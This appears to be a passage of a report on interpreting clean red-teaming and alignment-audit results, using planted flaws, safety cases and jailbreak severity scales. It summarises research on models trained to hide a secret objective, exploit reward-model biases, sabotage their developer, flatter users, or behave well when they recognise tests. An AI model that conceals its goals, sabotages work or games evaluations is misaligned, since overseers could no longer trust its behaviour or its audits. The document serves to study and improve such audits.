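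The method still works when the testers find no real faults. If they find all 20 planted faults and nothing else, their detection power is at least 86%, with 95% confidence, by the formula behind the rule of three. If the program had a 30% chance of containing a real fault before testing, finding none lowers that chance to about 6% or less.

Mutation testing automates the planting of flaws. A tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the program's existing tests on every copy. The tests' score is the share of copies that fail at least one of them. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and the only tests use orders of £20 and £80. A copy that charges for delivery at exactly £50 passes both, so the engineers learn that they need a test at £50. Engineers have to leave out of the count any changes that don't affect what the program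 does, because no test could catch them. A good score shows only that the tests catch small mistakes. Tests that catch every altered copy may never check what happens when two customers buy the last item at the same moment.

### Comparing two teams

Engineers can also estimate the number of remaining flaws without planting any, by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, its 20 imply a total of 30. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so 5 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

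If two teams find a and b flaws, with c in common, the estimated total is a × b ÷ c. If both teams find nothing, this is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. That result could come from two excellent teams searching a flawless program or two incompetent teams searching one with 1,000 flaws. Comparing the teams' findings therefore doesn't help interpret a null result, but testing whether they find deliberately planted flaws does.

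The estimate is also too low if both teams look in the same places. Suppose a program has 60 flaws, 30 in the login page and 30 in the installer, and both teams examine only the login page. They could find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common. They would then estimate that 5 flaws remain, when 35 do. If the teams instead divide the program between them, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high. With only 2 flaws in common, they would estimate that the program has 150 flaws in total.

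### A model with a secret objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether human investigators could find a flaw planted in a model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the set-up. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that scores its answers. The researchers taught a model about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit these biases, even where users wouldn't want it to, and then to hide this objective when asked about it. Making the model took several months.

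Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed despite extensive efforts. VentureBeat doesn't report how long each team took, but quotes Marks as saying that human teams spend a few days on such audits.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the success largely to the samples of training data. The contest can't show whether this is right, because the team that lacked the data also lacked the weights. It also can't give a precise detection rate, because three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, and a team that has learned the answer can't be tested again.

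Researchers can repeat a test with AI investigators as often as they like, because each copy starts without knowing the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, training data and tools for examining the model's internals found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the agents' attempts were independent, four would have been enough for a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87<sup>4</sup>), so either the agents often failed in the same way or correct answers were lost when the findings were combined.

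Later methods do much better on this kind of model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona to review a model's answers honestly. It reports 96% accuracy at detecting the concealed behaviour in a Llama version of the model. When asked to review itself, that model never admitted to the behaviour. But anyone who develops a method on a model whose secret is public knows what the method should find. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the sandbagging contest, warn that success with such knowledge is weak evidence that a method would have worked without it.

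### Larger collections of planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models to have each behaviour, 56 in total. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

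The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the agent's success rate because it followed false leads they produced.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the average across all tools was 22.2%. If a company initially saw a 30% chance that its model had such a behaviour, a failed search would lower that to about 5% at the 86.6% success rate, but only to about 25% at the 22.2% rate. A company auditing a new model doesn't know which rate applies.

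Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent must always make ten guesses. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model or wrongly report finding nothing.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) included models without flaws in their tests. One team trained pairs of models that did almost equally well on ordinary inputs, but one model in each pair had a hidden flaw. Another team had to identify the flawed one, so guessing would be right half the time. In the first round, the flawed image classifiers labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck.

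| How the team compared the two classifiers | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Perturbing their internal activity | 43% |
| Adding random noise to pictures | 58% |
| Matching up their internal features | 60% |
| Finding which pixels influenced each answer | 73% |
| Making small changes designed to fool them | 82% |
| The same, after a hint that pointed to trucks | 100% |

Even the last method did not reveal the red triangle. Results with language models also depended on hints. The team uncovered one assistant's secret instructions without hints, but needed hints to notice that another model was promoting a brand of detergent, and very strong hints to notice that a third had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. An auditor of a real model gets no hints and usually has no flawless version of the model to compare it with.

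### A test of a real audit

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's audits of new models before release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a lighter version of such an audit would detect a model that was sabotaging the company.

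They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated tool produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models, and he classified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32.

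The automated tool flagged only one saboteur on its own. It had marked individual conversations correctly in almost every case, but it lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. An auditor who read only the summary would have wrongly concluded that the search had found no flaw.

The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and some wrote openly about their goal. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would catch an overt saboteur. They suggest repeating the test with models that sabotage subtly, conceal their aims or recognise when they are being tested.

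### Are planted flaws like real ones?

The main objection to all these results is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one, or may be a different kind of flaw. In one round of the evil-twin contest, the flawed model contained extra components that its twin lacked, because of how the first team had trained it. Spotting these components identified the flawed model, but would not help anyone find a flaw that arose by itself.

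Less obvious giveaways are common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after planting, using the first few words of random web pages. A model that had learned false facts about baking cakes showed traces of baking whatever the page was about. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

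That remedy turned out to be unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven different methods to plant three harmless quirks in models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that all models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. One of their search tools was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Mixing in unrelated data made quirks harder for this tool to find in two of eight comparisons, made them easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

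The tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the quirk. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that they had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model. The rate fell to 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into a model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger ones.

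Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. They examined 19 small models trained this way and found that a simple tool for reading internal activity worked better on the less damaged ones. They suggest averaging a model's weights with those of the original model, which makes its behaviour more normal but can weaken the flaw.

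Testers need to check that a planted flaw shows up in the model's behaviour before using it to judge a search, because sometimes it barely does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. An investigator who found 7 of the 13 behaviours might have found all that were present.

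Flaws that nobody planted allow a more direct comparison. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system look for surprising behaviour in models' answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, one model misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

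The researchers then asked another AI model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Three kinds of tools for reading internal activity did not improve its predictions, though all three had helped investigators find planted flaws. The researchers think that a planted quirk often shows up as an idea out of place in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. Predicting the effect of an edit also differs from discovering a hidden objective, so the tools might still help find hidden objectives that arise naturally.

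This is enough evidence to distrust a detection rate based on only one way of planting flaws. Testers can plant each flaw in several ways and rely on the lowest rate rather than the average. They can also add flaws that arose naturally. Karvonen and colleagues can find and investigate these for $1 to $2 each, though most are ordinary mistakes rather than secret plans.

Another option is a retrospective test, in which searchers look for real failures that were found in the past. A software company can give them the version of its program from just before it fixed a serious bug. Anthropic could give a new red team the safeguards from its public demonstration of February 2025, which had at least one universal jailbreak. The searchers mustn't already know about the failure, so if they are AI models, it has to be more recent than their training data.

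Past failures are also a biased sample, because somebody had to discover each one. The most useful are those that appeared during use after a search had found no flaws, since the original searchers missed them.

### Making searches less alike

Positive controls are least informative about a shared blind spot, because the people who plant flaws usually know the same attacks as the people who look for them. Having outsiders plant the flaws helps a little, but adding a different kind of search helps more. In the earlier example with a 20% blind spot, a third search like the first two lowered the risk only from 8.2% to 7.9%. A third search that found only half of all flaws, but found them equally often inside and outside the blind spot, would have lowered it to 4.3%.

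In AuditBench, for example, an agent with only chat detected a model's unusually strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but detected a model's deference to users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. When the agent could also read reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it detected the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41. Across all 14 behaviours, its success rate was lower with Petri, at 30.9%, than with chat alone.

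Suppose a company can do only two runs, and that they succeed or fail independently. Two runs with chat alone would find these two behaviours 73% of the time on average. One run with chat alone and one with Petri would find them 85% of the time, although the agent with Petri is the weaker investigator overall.

Testers can use planted flaws to check how much two searches overlap. If each search finds 20 of 40 planted flaws and the searches are independent, both will find about 10 of the same flaws, and together they will find about 30. If both find the same 20, the second search has found no additional planted flaws.

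Different kinds of access are especially valuable when a model may recognise tests. Kaur considers a model that works out that it is being tested and then chooses a single policy, such as behaving well throughout. Every conversation then reflects the same choice, which limits what any number of conversations can reveal. Examining the training data might get around this limit, because the model's behaviour during the test can't change that data.

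Incentives also affect whether searchers find flaws, as with the thirteen image-classifier defences that survived their designers' attacks but not outsiders'. Paying searchers for each confirmed flaw and letting them publish it gives them a reason to keep looking after the developer would like to stop.

A second organisation can bring different incentives and methods, but only if it does its own search. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. A review can catch mistakes in the reasoning, but finding flaws that the original audits missed requires a new search. Anthropic has proposed "many largely-independent lines of defense", including audits of models' internals, red-teaming and monitoring after release. These would be less independent than they look if they all relied on the same AI model to decide what counts as suspicious.

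## What may be claimed after a clean search, and for how long?

A company that knows how often its testers find planted flaws can work out how strong the evidence of safety is when they find no real ones. It still has to connect that evidence to a decision, such as whether to release a model. It can do this in a safety case, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for AI systems trained through debate.

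### The claim that a null result supports

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) want developers to describe the whole system and its setting, name the outcomes it must not cause, and show that each outcome is unlikely enough. They distinguish four kinds of argument. A search that finds no flaw can support any of them, but each kind calls for a different search.

| Argument | The search that found nothing | What else must be true |
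|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model couldn't cause the harm | Testers tried to get it to do dangerous tasks | They got its best performance |
| Control: safeguards would prevent the harm | A red team attacked the safeguards | The red team was at least as strong as real attackers |
| Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but won't | Auditors looked for misbehaviour | The model didn't behave well just because it recognised the tests |
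| Deference: trusted AI advisers judge the system safe | The advisers looked for reasons to object | The advisers are competent and honest |

Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and to withdraw approval quickly if new evidence undermines the safety case.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for an inability argument about hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It has four steps:

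1. The developer lists the ways the model could cause serious harm, for example by helping an unskilled person break into a company's network.
2. For each one, it chooses a task that testers can run safely, such as breaking into a practice network.
3. It sets the test conditions, such as which tools the model gets.
4. It runs the tests, and the model fails them.

The model's failure means little if the list of dangers omits the real one, if the practice network is harder to break into than a real one, or if attackers would give the model better tools. Someone who is 95% sure of the test result, and 95% sure that each of these three problems is absent, should be only 81% sure of all four if the doubts are independent. Running the tests more often doesn't reduce the doubts about the list, the network or the tools.

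Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims, as part of a trustworthiness argument, that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this claim on the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and two arguments about training. The assessment results by themselves justify only "unlikely".

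Four modest reasons together make a strong case only if they can fail independently. If Anthropic's tests can't detect some kind of misalignment, earlier models may have had it too, so experience with them adds little evidence. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that other measures would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

### From hours of testing to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) links red-teaming to harm in the real world. A hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse that effort prevents. A null result gives only a lower limit on the effort, but the same reasoning works. With invented numbers, it goes as follows:

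1. The developer estimates the harm without safeguards. Say 100 people a year try to make a certain weapon, an AI assistant's help raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and each success kills 1,000 people. An unguarded assistant then adds 900 expected deaths a year.
2. A red team spends 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards and finds no way past them. By the rule of three, people like these testers would succeed fewer than 3 times per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence.
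3. The developer estimates how long attackers persist. If they give up after 20 hours on average, 1,000 hours of their time includes about 50 people giving up and at most 3 getting through. So at most 3 in 53, or 5.7%, get the assistant's help.
4. The guarded assistant therefore adds at most 51 expected deaths a year (5.7% of 900).
5. The developer compares this with the limit it has set. If the limit is 10 deaths, it needs about 5,300 hours of testing without a success.

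More testing can't correct the other estimates. Nobody knows well how many people try to make the weapon each year, and if the number is 1,000, the calculation gives 510 deaths. The calculation also assumes that every attacker starts from scratch. If the first to succeed publishes the technique, all 100 attackers get the assistant's help and the figure returns to 900. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep estimating the effort attackers need after release, so that it can respond before many people have the technique.

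### What a reader needs to know

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Threat model and access | A result for people using a chat window doesn't cover attackers who have the model's weights |
| People, skills and hours | "Extensive testing" could mean two days or two years |
| Unit of trial | One expert's hundred linked prompts are a single trial |
| Detection power on a positive control | A weak search and a safe system both produce a null result |
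| Stopping rule | The company may have stopped at a convenient moment |
| Near misses | Getting nine answers out of ten is a warning |
| Definition of success | A strict definition can exclude serious failures |

The stopping rule matters most when a company fixes each flaw and tests again until a team finds nothing. Suppose the fixes don't help, and each team has a 50% chance of finding a flaw. The company then has a 94% chance of getting a clean result within four rounds. If it publishes only that result, readers will think the system is much safer than it is.

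Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which developers would complete for each model and type of harm. It has no separate fields for hours, people, stopping rule or near misses, although Kaur wants developers to register their sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. It adds useful items, such as how often the search succeeds against an acceptable system and whether the model still refuses when testers reword a request. In the last field, developers say whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible clean test to rule out.

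Developers already have most of these figures but seldom publish them. In nine public reports, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both the harmful cases and the trials. Almost no laboratory reports how often its search succeeds on a positive control.

Companies also use red-teaming to compare systems. In a statement about access to Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that tests had shown its safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing attack success rates is justified when the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and measure them accurately.

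To illustrate the first condition, they imagine researchers comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Comparing a model that faced one attempt per request with a model that faced fifty is just as misleading. The second condition can fail if the grader makes mistakes. If attackers get three harmful answers and the grader misses half of such answers at random, it has a one in eight chance of reporting none.

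Comparing two systems also takes more data than setting an upper limit for one. Testers can rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence after 299 clean prompts, but Kaur calculates that they need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%.

### Rewriting "no jailbreaks were found"

A company with an imaginary chatbot could replace this claim with:

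> Between 2 and 27 November 2026, 40 paid testers spent 1,200 hours attacking version 3 of our safeguards through the ordinary chat window. We set the number of hours in advance. Nobody found a reusable technique that got detailed answers to at least eight of our ten questions about chemical weapons. Two people got five answers. The same testers found such a technique in 9 of 12 test versions where we had planted a weakness. We estimate with 95% confidence that testers of similar skill would need more than 400 hours on average to find one in version 3, or more than $50,000 of labour at $125 an hour. This estimate does not cover automated attacks, other subjects or later versions. We will withdraw it on 1 March 2027 unless we have repeated the test.

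If a reader thought there was a 30% chance that such a technique existed, a clean search with a detection power of 75% (9 out of 12) lowers that chance to about 10%. With only 12 trials, though, the true detection power could plausibly be as low as 47%, in which case the chance falls only to 18%. Real weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones.

### Why the claim expires

The report of what the testers did in November will stay true, but the $50,000 figure is a forecast of what attackers would have to spend. If better tools double attackers' speed every six months, that figure falls to $12,500 within a year. If someone publishes a working technique, the next attacker pays almost nothing. And if the company loosens a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards, the forecast no longer describes the current system.

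The standard can change too. Three new versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect between 29 April and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). The company's August risk report describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anyone who claims that a model is below a threshold therefore has to say which version of the policy they mean.

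Events can also contradict a claim. Anthropic had rated the risk that its models will do things like tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low", but in August it raised the rating to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three Anthropic models carried out during internal tests.

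### Keeping a claim up to date

**Scheduled retesting.** Under METR's (2025) sample safety framework, a company reassesses the framework at least once a year or after a material change. A year is too long to rely on a jailbreak test, since UK AISI developed its automated attack only a month after Anthropic's clean result of January 2026. The security company Gray Swan tests each new release and states what it counts as one trial. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of getting help with chemical weapons within one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon.

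Companies can also test their systems against techniques that others have found. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the forum's members, which are leading AI companies, have shared collections of jailbreaks.

**Standing bounties** keep the search going between tests, but an unclaimed bounty is as hard to interpret as the unclaimed prize in Schneier's burglary contest. Researchers may also have trouble reporting a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies.

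**Monitoring and rapid repair** support a different claim, that flaws don't last long. If attackers find a new technique twice a year and the company blocks each one within five days, the system is vulnerable about 3% of the time. If each repair takes two months, it is vulnerable a third of the time. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to monitor key reporting channels around the clock. Fast repairs help when an attack takes weeks or people can undo the damage, but not when one leaked answer is enough to make a weapon. Each repair also changes the system, so the company has to test it again.

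OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layered defences for models: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during use by staff, and further protections after release. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through. But if one attack in 20 uses a trick that no layer can detect, at least one in 20 gets through, fifty times as many.

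If the same trick defeats every layer of a defense, a red team that doesn't know the trick will find nothing wrong with any of them. Different teams should therefore test the layers, and some should attack all of them together.

### Grading the breaks

Anthropic proposed a scale for jailbreak severity when the export controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June 2026. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CNAS had proposed its own criteria four days earlier.

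| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work turns it into a real attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| Does it work only on single questions, or on long tasks too? | No separate criterion | Depth |

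In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the scores on its four criteria to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one before. A technique that takes attackers no further than their existing tools gets level 0 in this calculation, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can then raise the level, for example if the technique reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

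Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then would have rated higher, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Testers can use a scale like this to decide in advance what counts as a success and to report lesser failures. But "no critical jailbreak" becomes easier to claim as other companies' models improve, even if the system gives attackers the same help as before. Anyone who makes this claim should therefore say which other tools they compared the system with, and when. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low ratings, so someone else should check the ratings.

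In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a jailbreak rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### What companies and governments require

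Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that it can be hard to set thresholds and decide which safeguards are sufficient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether 1,000 hours of searching without finding a flaw are enough to justify a safety claim.

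Companies can still act on their own judgement. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Outsiders could check that decision more easily if Anthropic named the test results that would satisfy it.

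*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. Outsiders can check more easily whether a company has a defence than whether its red team tried hard enough, but having the defence doesn't show that it works.

METR's sample framework, which includes independent outside assessments and deadlines for reporting serious incidents, gives some idea of what regulators expect. METR based it mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and partly on SB 53, a California transparency law. METR does not claim that the sample fully complies with either or that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

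In the United States, CNAS wants the government to meet monthly with developers to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead, and to test whether reported jailbreaks work on other companies' models. Anthropic has promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A model's failure on such tests could support an inability argument. But the government is not releasing the framework, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks or how hard testers must try to get a model's best performance.
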